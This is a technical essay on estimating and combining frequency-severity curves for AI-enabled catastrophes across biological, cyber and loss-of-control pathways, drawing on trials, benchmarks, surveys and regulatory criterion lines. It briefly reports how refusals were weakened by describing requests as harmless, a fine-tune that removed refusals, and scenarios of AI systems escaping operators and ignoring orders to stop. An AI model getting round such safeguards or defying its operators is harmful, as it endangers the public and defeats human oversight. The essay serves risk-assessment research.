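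AI forecasters could make it much cheaper to produce estimates for every branch of a model. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. He adds that researchers still need to learn how much worse they do on other kinds of question, including conditional ones. A frequency-severity curve for AI consists mostly of conditional questions about rare events, so for now an AI forecaster's curve should be shown beside the human ones and labeled separately.

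### Rules for an honest plot

- Draw both the mean and the median, and label them. In a lognormal band that spans a factor of 70, the mean is at about the 74th percentile, which can look like a mistake to readers who expect the line to run through the middle. If the band spans more than a factor of about 50,000, the mean lies above the 95th percentile.
- State for each input whether its range describes variability or knowledge uncertainty.
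- Say that the percentiles apply at each N separately. Print expected annual deaths beside the graph, with a range calculated from the whole family.
- Put the individual experts' curves behind the band as thin lines, and name the method used to average them.
- Where two models diverge, as the two epidemic tails do, draw a band for each. The equal weights in the first table of this section are a guess, and readers should be able to reject it.
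- Stop the band where the model stops. Righetti's has no severity distribution below 10,000 deaths, so a line extended to 50 would be decoration.
- Write in the caption that the band covers only the scenarios in the model, since it leaves out those nobody has imagined.
- Publish the model in a form that lets readers enter their own numbers, as Righetti does with an online calculator.

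## Updating the curve as AI capabilities change

The depot's engineers can use the same curve for years because the depot hardly changes. Its valves will stick about as often next year as last year, and the town will be the same distance away. If the owner adds a second tank, the engineers redo the calculation.

AI changes much faster. METR (2026) counted four frontier models released while the laboratory trial with novices was still running. Safeguards change quickly too. Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's blocks on biology questions by about 85% in August, two months after releasing the model.

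An annual frequency is a rate, so it doesn't have to hold for a whole year. Just as someone can drive at 100 km/h for ten minutes, an epidemic frequency of 0.01 a year can be right for three months and wrong after that.

### Conditional and dated curves

A conditional curve, F(N | c, s), gives the expected number of events per year that kill N or more people while AI capabilities are at level c and safeguards are in state s. Righetti's biological model supplies two such curves. The frequency of epidemics is 0.15% a year if AI has passed neither of the model's two thresholds, and 1.05% if it has passed both and nobody has added safeguards. Neither figure depends on which AI models exist, so a new release can change which figure applies but doesn't make either obsolete.

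For a particular date, the assessor weights the conditional curves by the chance that each condition holds:

F_t(N) = Σ P_t(c, s) × F(N | c, s)

P_t(c, s) is the chance that capability level c and safeguards s are in place at date t. Summing over every combination of c and s gives the curve for that date. If there is a 50% chance that AI has passed both thresholds and a 50% chance that it has passed neither, the frequency for that date is 0.5 × 0.15% + 0.5 × 1.05%, or 0.6% a year. A one-in-six chance that AI has passed both, and otherwise neither, is enough to double the 0.15% baseline.

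The 0.6% averages the frequencies in the two cases, weighted by how likely the assessor thinks each case is. The two conditional curves should appear beside it so that readers who later learn that AI has passed the thresholds can switch to the higher curve without waiting for a new assessment.

The weights matter most at high death tolls. The next table uses invented probabilities and adds Righetti's third threshold, at which AI can design a virus comparable to COVID-19.

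| Thresholds passed | Chance | Epidemics per year | F(100 million) | Share of dated F(100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 0.0015 | 0.00000075 | Under 1% |
| Laboratory and planning | 45% | 0.0105 | 0.000005 | 3% |
| Those two and virus design | 10% | 0.013 | 0.00065 | 96% |
| Dated curve | | 0.0067 | 0.000068 | |

The least likely capability level accounts for a fifth of the epidemics but nearly all of those that kill more than 100 million people. Halving that level's probability from 10% to 5% would roughly halve the curve's frequency for epidemics that large.

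### Rates that change over time

For a period of several years, the assessor adds up the dated frequency over time. The expected number of events between t₀ and t₁ is

Λ(N) = ∫ F_t(N) dt, from t₀ to t₁

and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−Λ) if events are independent and the future course of the rate is known. When the rate changes in steps, the integral is just each rate multiplied by how long it lasts.

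At the baseline rate, the three-year total is 3 × 0.15%, or 0.45%. If AI passes both thresholds after one year, the total is 0.15% + 2 × 1.05%, or 2.25%. (The chance of at least one epidemic is slightly lower, at 2.22%.) If the date is unknown, the assessor can average over the possible dates. With equal chances that AI passes both thresholds now, after one year, after two years or not within the period, the totals are 3.15%, 2.25%, 1.35% and 0.45%, which average 1.8%.

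By the same calculation, if working safeguards arrive six months after AI passes the thresholds, the delay adds 0.45 percentage points, as much as three years at the baseline. METR argues that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, since building and testing them can take months.

A sudden step in the rate is a simplification, because attacks would lag behind the model that made them possible. Righetti's laboratory threshold allows people three months to make a virus. Users also need time to learn what a new model can do, and other companies need time to build tools around it. The rate should also vary within the year, because cyber risk peaks temporarily after a model's release. If worms that cause $10 billion in damage normally have a frequency of 0.05 a year and a new model triples that rate for two months, the expected number for the year is about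 0.067.

### Checking which condition holds

Righetti defined both thresholds as the results of randomised trials, but nobody appears to have run either trial as specified. The novice trial by Hong and colleagues came closest, but most participants were undergraduates instead of science graduates, and they had eight weeks instead of three months and worked with a harmless virus instead of influenza. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Assessors who want a result for every new model therefore use benchmarks, as SaferAI did for cyberattacks.

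The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, mainly about why a laboratory experiment has failed and how to fix it. The 1.5% forecast in the survey by Williams and colleagues was based on this test, and AI passed the test years before most participants expected.

Taken literally, the condition was met and the 1.5% applied immediately, but the later panel's much lower estimate suggests that few forecasters believed this. A question-answering test is probably a poor substitute for a test of laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' average score on the virology test from 5% to 28%, but in the laboratory it made no significant difference to how many novices finished the work. An assessor who used the first result as the condition would have chosen a curve several times higher than an assessor who used the second.

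By April 2026, the comparison with experts had stopped being useful. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, gave an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 four tests of expert knowledge. The model scored 52% on the virology test, higher than any of the experts who had taken it. It also beat the experts on the tests of molecular biology and dangerous pathogens, and beat nearly all of them on a test of knowledge that only a few specialists have.

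A score of 52% leaves room for improvement, so the benchmark can still rank models. But without human scores that high for comparison, nobody knows how much more dangerous a model is at 70% than at 52%.

A saturated test no longer helps an assessor update the curve. Suppose an assessor gives a 20% chance that AI has passed Righetti's thresholds. A model that has passed them is certain to beat the experts on a benchmark, and a model that hasn't has a 30% chance of doing so. If the model beats the experts, Bayes' rule raises the chance that AI has passed the thresholds to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3), or 45%, and the dated frequency rises from 0.33% to 0.56% a year. Once every new model beats the experts, whether or not it has passed the thresholds, the same result leaves the chance at 20%. The assessor then needs a different test, and should not take the lack of further movement as a sign that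 the risk has levelled off.

METR proposes running a large trial about every six months and using its results to check the faster benchmarks run in between. Before each trial, forecasters can estimate the risk implied by each possible result. The panel described by Parry and colleagues gave a median outbreak risk of 0.3% if 5% of participants succeeded at the core laboratory tasks, and 1.3% if half did. An assessor can then use such estimates to update the curve on the day a trial's results come out.

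The panel's median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts imply slow progress, but many of the failures in the original trial came from problems that better models might solve. Hong and colleagues found that the AI models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. SecureBio found that by 2026, leading models outperformed the median expert on computer-based tasks, including designing DNA fragments.

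Company judgements point to a higher risk than the trial does. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. This judgement is similar to Righetti's laboratory threshold, but it doesn't establish a rise of 10 percentage points. It is a good reason not to put the chance that AI has passed the thresholds near zero, while the trial is a weaker reason not to put that chance near one, because the models it used are well over a year old.

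### Safeguards and defences

The 1.05% estimate is based on the assumption that nobody responds to the new capabilities, which is already untrue. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explained that the two are the same model. Fable has strong biology and cyber safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. One capability level therefore comes with two sets of safeguards, and a curve for a given date has to include both, along with the chance that an attacker gets through the application process.

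Safeguards need their own tests, because a capability score is weak evidence of how well they work. When SecureBio asked GPT-5.5 for help with restricted tasks, the model sometimes refused and then gave part of the answer. Describing a request as harmless also weakened some refusals. SecureBio tested early versions without OpenAI's outer filters, so the released product may do better. Counting blocked requests can't replace these tests. Anthropic made its 85% cut to reduce false alarms and kept its blocks on virology and toxicology, so the risk may have risen very little.

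AI can also help defenders. Anthropic uses the capabilities of Mythos 5.1 in a security product for businesses, which could lower the chance of a successful attack used in the cyber curve. Faster detection and vaccines would mainly reduce the number of deaths in an epidemic. If better preparation halved the deaths from every epidemic in Righetti's AI scenario, F(100,000) would fall by 8%, from 0.010 to 0.0092, under the lognormal severity distribution, while F(10 million) would fall by two-thirds, from 0.00053 to 0.00017.

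Defences often take longer to arrive than capabilities. A company can release a model to millions of people in a day, while hospitals and vaccine factories take years to build. An assessor should therefore count a defence only once it works, not when a government announces it.

### Models that nobody can recall

A closed model runs only on its developer's computers, so the developer can tighten its safeguards or withdraw it if a trial shows that it is more dangerous than people thought. This is impossible with open weights, the files that let anyone run a model on their own hardware. METR limits its proposal for trials every six months to releases that a company can largely reverse.

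Suppose a model raises the frequency of epidemics from 0.15% to 1.05% a year, and a trial reveals this after six months. If the model is closed and new safeguards then remove 90% of the increase, the model adds about 1.3 percentage points over ten years: 0.45 in the first six months and about 0.86 in the remaining nine and a half years. If its weights are open and nothing else changes, it adds 9 points over the same period. The developer can no longer reduce that figure, though better public defences could.

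The pre-release assessment of an open model therefore has to cover what people might later do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI tried this with its gpt-oss model. The company trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser and data from experts. This version no longer refused harmful requests. It still fell short of human experts at debugging laboratory protocols, and it performed about as well as other open models on several tests.

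That is a sensible way to estimate an open model's worst case at release, but the worst case may get worse as people improve the model with new training methods and tools. For a curve drawn at a given date, the best open model released by then sets a minimum for the capabilities available without a developer's safeguards. If open models trail closed ones by a year, safeguards on a closed model delay access to similar capabilities without safeguards by about a year.

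### Sudden jumps near a critical threshold

A dated curve works best if assessors can see a change coming. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) considers the possibility that AI systems become dangerous suddenly. Similarly, a ball resting in a hollow on a slowly tilting board stays put until the hollow can no longer hold it, then rolls away.

In Perrier's model, the tilt is a parameter α, which might stand for computing power, a system's independence or the intensity of attacks on it. While α is below a critical value α_c, the system is safe and the loss Y is zero. Above α_c, the system jumps to a new state and causes a loss. Since α varies at random, there is always some chance of a crossing. The main result is that, for large losses,

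Pr(Y > y) = Pr(α ≥ α_c + η(y))

where η(y) is how far past the threshold α must go to cause a loss of y. Perrier assumes that η(y) shrinks towards zero as y grows. The chance of an enormous loss is then almost the same as the chance of crossing the threshold at all. On a frequency-severity graph this would be a flat line, like the point mass for extinction, and an assessor would only have to estimate how often systems cross.

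The proof contradicts this assumption further on. There, the loss grows in proportion to (α − α_c)^(mp), where m and p are positive constants, so that

η(y) ≈ C × y^(1/(mp))

This increases with y, so a larger loss now requires α to go further past the threshold, and the chance of crossing is only an upper limit on the chance of a large loss. Whether the tail is heavy then depends on how α is assumed to vary, not on the jump. With m = ½ and p = 2, the loss is proportional to the distance past the threshold. If that distance follows a power law, so does the loss, but if it follows a bell curve, very large losses are extremely rare.

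Perrier's working example does not produce a jump either. It describes the system with the function V = x³ − αx, whose low points are the stable states, and its critical value is α = 0. When α is below zero, the function has no low point, so there is no safe state. When α is above zero, it has one at x = √(α/3), which moves gradually away from zero as α rises.

Perrier describes the work as a toy model, does not fit it to AI data and leaves open what α would be in practice. Sudden jumps may still happen. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its assessment, sudden changes in capabilities and tendencies as models grow. This acknowledges uncertainty but does not support Perrier's particular equations.

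Gradual improvement can also look like a jump. In the novice trial, the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues monitored, although no more of its members finished the core tasks. If a task has five steps and people complete each one 55% of the time, 5% of them finish. Raising the success rate at each step to 76% raises the share who finish to 25%. Someone who recorded only the finishers would see a sudden fivefold increase that they could have anticipated by recording each step.

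### Expiry dates and new estimates

Every dated curve should carry an expiry date, based on how fast the condition could change. Suppose AI has not yet passed the thresholds but has a 5% chance of doing so each month, and the assessor will accept an error of up to a factor of two in the frequency of epidemics. After about three and a half months, the chance that AI has passed the thresholds reaches one in six, which doubles the baseline, so the curve should expire then. With a 2% chance each month, it should expire after about nine months. After the expiry date, users should treat the curve as a historical document, even if there is no new one.

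Some events should lead analysts to replace a curve early. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capabilities. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A cyber curve drawn in August would have needed re-estimating that day. The table gives other examples.

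| Event | Example from 2026 | What to estimate again |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a capability threshold | GPT-6 Astra, September | Attackers' chance of success |
| A developer changes a safeguard | Claude Fable 5, August | Share of attackers that safeguards stop |
| A trial reports its results | Novice laboratory trial, February | Laboratory success rate |
| A serious precursor event occurs | Break-ins by AI agents, July | Chance that an incident grows into a catastrophe |

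A new model doesn't always need a new curve. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than its earlier Mythos 5, and kept the protections it already used for Opus 4.8. Such comparisons save work, but any error in the assessment of the earlier model carries over to the new one. They also don't capture the effect of making an existing capability cheaper or available to more people.

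Assessors should keep every old curve, with its dates, weights and conditions, so that others can score their forecasts. Suppose an assessor estimated the annual frequency of epidemics at 0.15% for four months, 0.6% for the next five and 1.05% for the last three. The forecast for the whole year was the time-weighted average, 0.56%. Someone who kept only the latest curve would wrongly score the assessor on 1.05%.

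One year without an epidemic would be almost no evidence for or against either figure. It is much easier to score forecasts of the inputs, such as the chance that a model passes a test by a certain date, the result of the next trial and the number of precursor events. Parry and colleagues did this after the novice trial, scoring their panel's forecasts on 12 questions. Of the 65 people who answered the follow-up survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

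The record also needs to include the exact wording of each condition. In August 2026, Anthropic updated its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A forecast that a model would reach "the novel weapons threshold" by December could be right under one definition and wrong under the other.

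## Adding the pathways into one societal risk curve

A health ministry that plans for mass-casualty events needs one curve for all of them, whatever their cause. To draw it, an assessor adds the exceedance frequencies of the separate pathways at each death toll:

F_total(N) = F_bio(N) + F_cyber(N) + F_control(N)

The depot's engineers did the same with their four accidents. On the graph, the assessor picks an N, reads the height of each pathway's curve there and adds the heights. Adding death tolls at a given frequency would be a mistake, because it would count separate disasters as if they happened together.

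Frequencies add even when the pathways are related, because the expected total number of events is the sum of the expected numbers from each pathway. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) prove that expected losses also add without requiring independence, as long as no loss is counted twice. Probabilities of "at least one event" don't add this way, so the assessor should convert them to frequencies first.

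The curves must also assume the same conditions. Righetti's AI scenario assumes that AI has passed two biological thresholds, while the worm survey's scenario assumes a freely downloadable model that makes professional hackers much more capable. Adding the two curves gives the risk in a world where both assumptions hold.

### A worked table

The table below combines the three pathways for such a world. Its biological column uses Righetti's AI scenario with the lognormal severity distribution. Every epidemic in that scenario passes the doubling test in the sample scope statement because AI at least doubles the frequency of attempts by each group of attackers.

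The cyber column starts from the superforecasters' forecast of 0.16 worms a year that cause $10 billion or more in damage. The rest of that column uses invented assumptions that one such worm in five kills at least 100 people and that the frequency then falls tenfold for each tenfold rise in deaths. The loss-of-control figures are all illustrative and follow the straight line used earlier, from 0.01 events a year at 50 deaths to an extinction rate of 0.00014 a year. Extinction is shown in its own column.

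| Deaths (N) | Biological (sourced) | Cyber (mostly illustrative) | Loss of control with survivors (illustrative) | Total without extinction | Extinction (illustrative) | Total with extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | At least 0.0105 | 0.0032 | 0.0049 | 0.0186 | 0.00014 | 0.0187 |
| 100,000 | 0.0100 | 0.00003 | 0.0017 | 0.0117 | 0.00014 | 0.0118 |
| 1 million | 0.0053 | 0.000003 | 0.0009 | 0.0062 | 0.00014 | 0.0063 |
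| 1 billion | 0.000000004 | 0.000000003 | 0.00008 | 0.00008 | 0.00014 | 0.00022 |

At 1,000 deaths, the biological pathway contributes a little over half of the total. This row is the least certain because the biological figure is a minimum, and the true value could be as high as the frequency of attempts, about 0.056. If the cyber experts' estimate of 0.53 worms a year replaced the superforecasters' 0.16, the cyber pathway would rise to about 0.0106, matching the biological minimum.

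Biology accounts for about 85% of the total at 100,000 and 1 million deaths. At a billion deaths, extinction and loss of control make up nearly all of the total. Switching to the Pareto tail would raise the biological figure at that level to 0.000005, still far below the other two.

The ranking also depends on the measure. Biological events rank first at the million-death level, but loss of control with survivors adds more than 300,000 expected deaths a year, over ten times as many as biological events. Nearly all of those loss-of-control deaths come from the highest death tolls on a curve for which there is no data.

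### Events that belong to two pathways

An AI system that escapes its operators' control and releases a virus belongs to both the biological pathway and loss of control. If both teams include such events, the sum counts them twice. The correct total subtracts the overlap:

F(A or B) = F(A) + F(B) − F(A and B)

Suppose epidemics account for 0.0005 of the table's loss-of-control frequency at 1 million deaths. If the biological team had also counted them, the total would have been 0.0067 instead of 0.0062.

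Assigning each event to a single pathway is easier than estimating the overlap between pathways. Under one workable rule, an event counts as loss of control if, when AI systems took the steps that caused most of the deaths, they were acting against their operators' intentions and the operators could not stop them. Any other event is classified by what killed most of the victims. It is biological if they died from infection or poison, and cyber if they died from the failure of computers or computer-run equipment.

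| Event | Pathway |
|---|---|
| A lone attacker makes a virus with a chatbot's help | Biological |
| An AI system that nobody can stop makes and releases a virus | Loss of control |
| Criminals direct AI agents to shut down hospitals | Cyber |
| The criminals' agents go on to black out a whole country and ignore orders to stop | Loss of control |
| Hackers disable a laboratory's safety systems and a virus escapes | Biological |

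This rule suits the existing estimates, since Righetti counts only attacks by people and the worm study leaves out attacks that an AI system starts by itself. Assessors should still record the means of killing in each loss-of-control event, because vaccines help against an epidemic whoever started it.

### One cause behind several pathways

A single model release could help virus makers and hackers at the same time, and one way around safeguards could work for both. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, distinguishes three mechanisms behind such dangers: a single point of failure, an outside trigger that raises losses across otherwise separate deployments, and harmful interactions between systems. One of its examples is a weakness common to all AI agents that disrupts them within a short period. The danger depends partly on whether developers settle on one preferred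 provider or spread their work over many.

Shared causes can greatly change the uncertainty band around the total, but they don't change its mean if each pathway's mean already allows for them. Suppose that for each of three pathways, F(1 million) is 0.001 if safeguards hold up well and 0.011 if they don't, and that there is a 30% chance they don't. A computer draws a value for each pathway, adds the three, and repeats this 10,000 times. In one version, it draws separately for each pathway. In the other, one draw decides whether safeguards hold up well in all three. The table gives the results to expect from a large number of runs.

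| | Mean | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pathway | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| One pathway's figures times three | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.033 |
| Simulated total, separate draws | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.023 |
| Simulated total, one shared draw | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.033 |

The mean of the total is 0.012 in both versions. With separate draws, all three pathways are high in only about 270 of the 10,000 runs, so adding the three 95th percentiles gives an upper limit that is too high. Adding the medians in this case gives 0.003, less than a quarter of the true median. With one shared draw, all three are high in about 3,000 runs, and adding the percentiles gives the correct result. The dependence between real pathways is probably somewhere between these extremes. The assessor therefore has to add the pathways within each run and then sort the totals, and can't build the band from three published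 ranges.

Within one pathway, however, a single error can defeat several layers of safeguards at once, as the 2026 break-ins suggested. This raises the pathway's mean as well as widening its band. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together, in which case nine of the ten add no protection.

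Touzet and colleagues review two standard tools for modelling such links. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. An assessor could put "safeguards fail" at the top and let it raise the frequency in all three pathways. A copula is a function that joins separate distributions without changing them and sets how often their extreme values occur together.

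Neither tool supplies the strength of the link. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which models the cost of AI services to the companies that sell them, finds no loss data on AI catastrophes for estimating how often extremes coincide. It suggests using evidence from cloud outages, compromised software updates and faulty model releases instead. These could show how failures spread among computer systems, but they offer little guidance on whether a bad year for cyberattacks is also a bad year for epidemics. The network seems better for that link because experts can at least debate a named cause.

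Forecasters' beliefs also link the pathways, because someone who expects rapid AI progress may give high figures for every one. If the same experts estimate all three, each run should use one expert's full set of answers, as in SaferAI's cyber models.

### Disasters that make each other worse

An epidemic kills more people if a cyberattack has shut down the hospitals. The addition rule still holds, but the curves that go into it are wrong if each team imagined its disaster striking an otherwise healthy world. Sienicki and Sienicki write the total loss in a general form:

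L = g(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ; D)

Each X is a disturbance in one domain, such as health or power, and D stands for the links and emergency responses that connect them. The function g can make the total larger or smaller than the sum of the individual disturbances, because some interactions spread damage and others help institutions contain it.

Epidemics and computer worms overlap by chance more often than it may seem, because epidemics last a long time. Suppose an epidemic lasts two years and worms that badly disrupt hospitals occur 0.032 times a year, a fifth of the superforecasters' 0.16. About 6% of epidemics would coincide with such a worm. If the worm raised an epidemic's death toll by a fifth, expected deaths from epidemics would rise by about 1%, and F(1 million) by less. Even if it doubled the toll, expected deaths would rise by about 6%, much less than the uncertainty in the event rate.

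Deliberate combinations are a greater concern because a group can make the events coincide, for example by releasing a virus and then attacking the hospitals. The sample scope statement would usually count both acts as one event, so the assessor should model the combination as its own scenario and remove it from the separate pathways.

When unrelated disasters overlap, some deaths can be counted twice. Suppose an epidemic would kill 1 million people alone and a worm would kill 100, but together they kill 1,200,100. The extra 200,000 people would have survived if either disaster had not happened, so a team that applies the scope statement's definition of N to each event separately will count them under both. Assigning them all to the deadlier event avoids this.

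Sienicki and Sienicki ask assessors to distinguish damage that spreads from failures with a common cause, because a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. For example, backup batteries at telephone exchanges would help if a blackout brought down the telephone network, but would make no difference if one software flaw disabled both the power grid and the telephone network.

### What the total leaves out

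Ziosi and colleagues say that a central challenge is making risk models comprehensive enough to capture links between pathways. The table is much less comprehensive than that. Its biological column covers only epidemics started by lone attackers or very small groups, and its cyber column covers only worms. It has no column for chemical weapons or for disasters that nobody has imagined.

These gaps bias the total downward, but it is not a lower bound on the true risk, because the estimates it includes could be too high. As a partial check, the 2026 expert panel's median forecasts of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 imply about 0.0002 events a year if AI progress is slow and 0.002 if it is rapid. The table's total at a billion deaths, including extinction, is about 0.0002, close to the slow-progress figure.

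That match means little because the table's largest inputs at that death toll are invented. With real inputs, a large gap would suggest a missing pathway or an error in one of the estimates.

### A survey of 24 AI risks

The largest set of ready-made numbers for a combined curve comes from the survey mentioned at the start, by the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

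The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The levels covered ten areas of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
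| Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. This description was deliberately short, so experts may have imagined different policies.

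Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10%. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
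| False information | 12.8% | At least 5% |

AI misalignment, the category closest to loss of control, fell by eight percentage points to 9%. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) stayed above 10% with mitigations. No risk fell below 5%.

Each expert's answers would give three points on a frequency-severity curve if the levels measured only deaths. An expert who put 30 points on "substantial", 35 on "severe" and 20 on "catastrophic" would then be assigning an 85% chance to at least one death within five years, 55% to at least 100 deaths and 20% to more than a million. If the rates were constant over those years, F would be about 0.38 at one death, 0.16 at 100 and 0.045 at a million.

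But the levels also measure money and harm to institutions, so a total surveillance state is catastrophic on this scale even if nobody dies. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities converts to about 0.048 events a year, nearly eight times the worked table's total at a million deaths. The two figures would agree if about one in eight of the catastrophes the experts had in mind killed more than a million people, but the survey had no question about that share. Each expert gave a single distribution across all ten areas, so we can't separate deaths from the other harms even with the study's public data.

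Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the areas may not be equivalent, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. The money scale also has a gap, since a $50 billion loss is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". The survey did not ask about single events, either. Slow harms such as rising inequality don't happen on a particular date, and an expert might have reached a million deaths by adding up many smaller disasters.

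Combining the 24 risks is harder still. If the 18 risks that each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that period would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. Even with mitigations, the same calculation gives about 80% for all 24.

The study supports neither figure. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this joint probability, and they expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated. Without an assumption about how the risks are related, the answers for business as usual show only that the chance of at least one catastrophe is no lower than 21.5%, the estimate for dangerous capabilities and the highest for any single risk. The chance would be that low if every other catastrophe occurred only alongside one from dangerous capabilities.

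MIT Sloan's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the probabilities into one figure because they aren't independent and the categories overlap. For a frequency-severity curve, the obstacle is the overlap, because expected numbers of separate events can be added even if the events are correlated. The study's supplement describes the categories as designed to be mutually exclusive, but according to a footnote in the paper, an AI system that helps make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If a company had released that system too early to beat a rival, and regulators had failed to stop it, the same attack could also count under "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure". Those two categories describe why disasters happen, so they can apply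 to all three pathways.

Press coverage made the overlap easy to miss. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the 12% for dangerous capabilities with mitigations and then "another 12%" for weapons and mass harm. A reader who adds these gets 24%, but the correct total would be 12% if both groups of experts had the same disasters in mind.

The way the experts were selected may also have raised the numbers. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their peers, and that having experts rate only their own specialities may have increased this effect. They describe the results as a summary of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

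A follow-up survey could fix most of these problems with fewer questions. It would give experts a rule for assigning each event to one pathway, and ask how many single events in each pathway they expect to kill at least 1,000, 100,000 and 1 million people. It would then ask for the chance of at least one such event from any pathway. Comparing that chance with the sum of the expected counts would show how strongly the experts think the pathways are linked.

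## Comparing the result with industrial criterion lines

In Righetti's AI scenario, lone attackers cause an epidemic that kills at least a million people about once every 190 years. To judge whether that rate is tolerable, a regulator needs a limit to compare it with. Safety agencies have published such limits, called criterion lines, for chemical works, dangerous cargoes and dams. If we extend one of these lines to a million deaths, the scenario's rate is far above it, but much of the gap comes from applying a limit for one site to the whole world.

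### Four published limits

Britain's limit is a single point. HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit applies to one "major industrial activity", such as a company's chemical works in one location, a pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. HSE took the figure from Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames, where ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable after improvements. HSE warned that the limit might not be valid for very different risks, such as burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums, and an epidemic is even less like an accident at a chemical works.

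Drawing a line through a point requires a slope. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major hazard sites and since withdrawn, assumed a slope of −1, which gives the line F = 0.01/N. The guidance put the upper edge of the broadly acceptable region a hundred times lower than this line.

The Dutch are stricter about large accidents. *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (Staatsblad, 2004), a decree on hazardous sites, defines group risk as the yearly chance that an accident at a site kills at least 10, 100 or 1,000 people. For transport routes, a later decree (Staatsblad, 2013) sets a reference value of 1 in 10,000 a year at 10 deaths and 1 in a million at 100 deaths. This line has a slope of −2 and ends at 1,000 deaths. *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid*, from the Dutch public safety institute NIPV, explains that such values guide decisions on group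 risk but are not binding legal limits.

In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the safety of many hydroelectric dams. The line in FERC's *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016) is F = 0.001/N, which is ten times stricter than HSE's. The chart ends at 10,000 deaths. If a dam failure could kill 1,000 people or more but has a chance below 1 in a million a year, FERC decides case by case, considering the dam's benefits and how much confidence the estimate deserves.

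The US Bureau of Reclamation, which owns many dams in the western states, uses a line with a different shape. In its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022), the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year up to 10 deaths, falls with a slope of −1 to 1 in a million at 1,000 deaths, and then stays flat. (The Bureau plots the chance of a failure against the estimated deaths from that failure instead of F(N), but the two are close enough for a rough comparison.) The line flattens because further reductions become uneconomic, and very safe dams would otherwise compete for money with more dangerous ones. The flat part therefore doesn't mean that a million deaths are as tolerable as a thousand. ANCOLD, Australia's committee on large dams, gave a similar reason for its own cut-off, saying that bringing every existing dam to lower risk levels would probably cost an unrealistic amount.

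The table extends all four lines to a million deaths, where the biological baseline is 0.00075 events a year.

| Criterion | What it covers | Death tolls it specifies | Limit per year at 10 deaths | Limit per year at 1 million deaths, extended | Baseline divided by limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, slope −1 | One site, pipeline or railway line | 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | 75,000 |
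| Dutch transport value | One transport route | 10 to 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 trillion | 75 billion |
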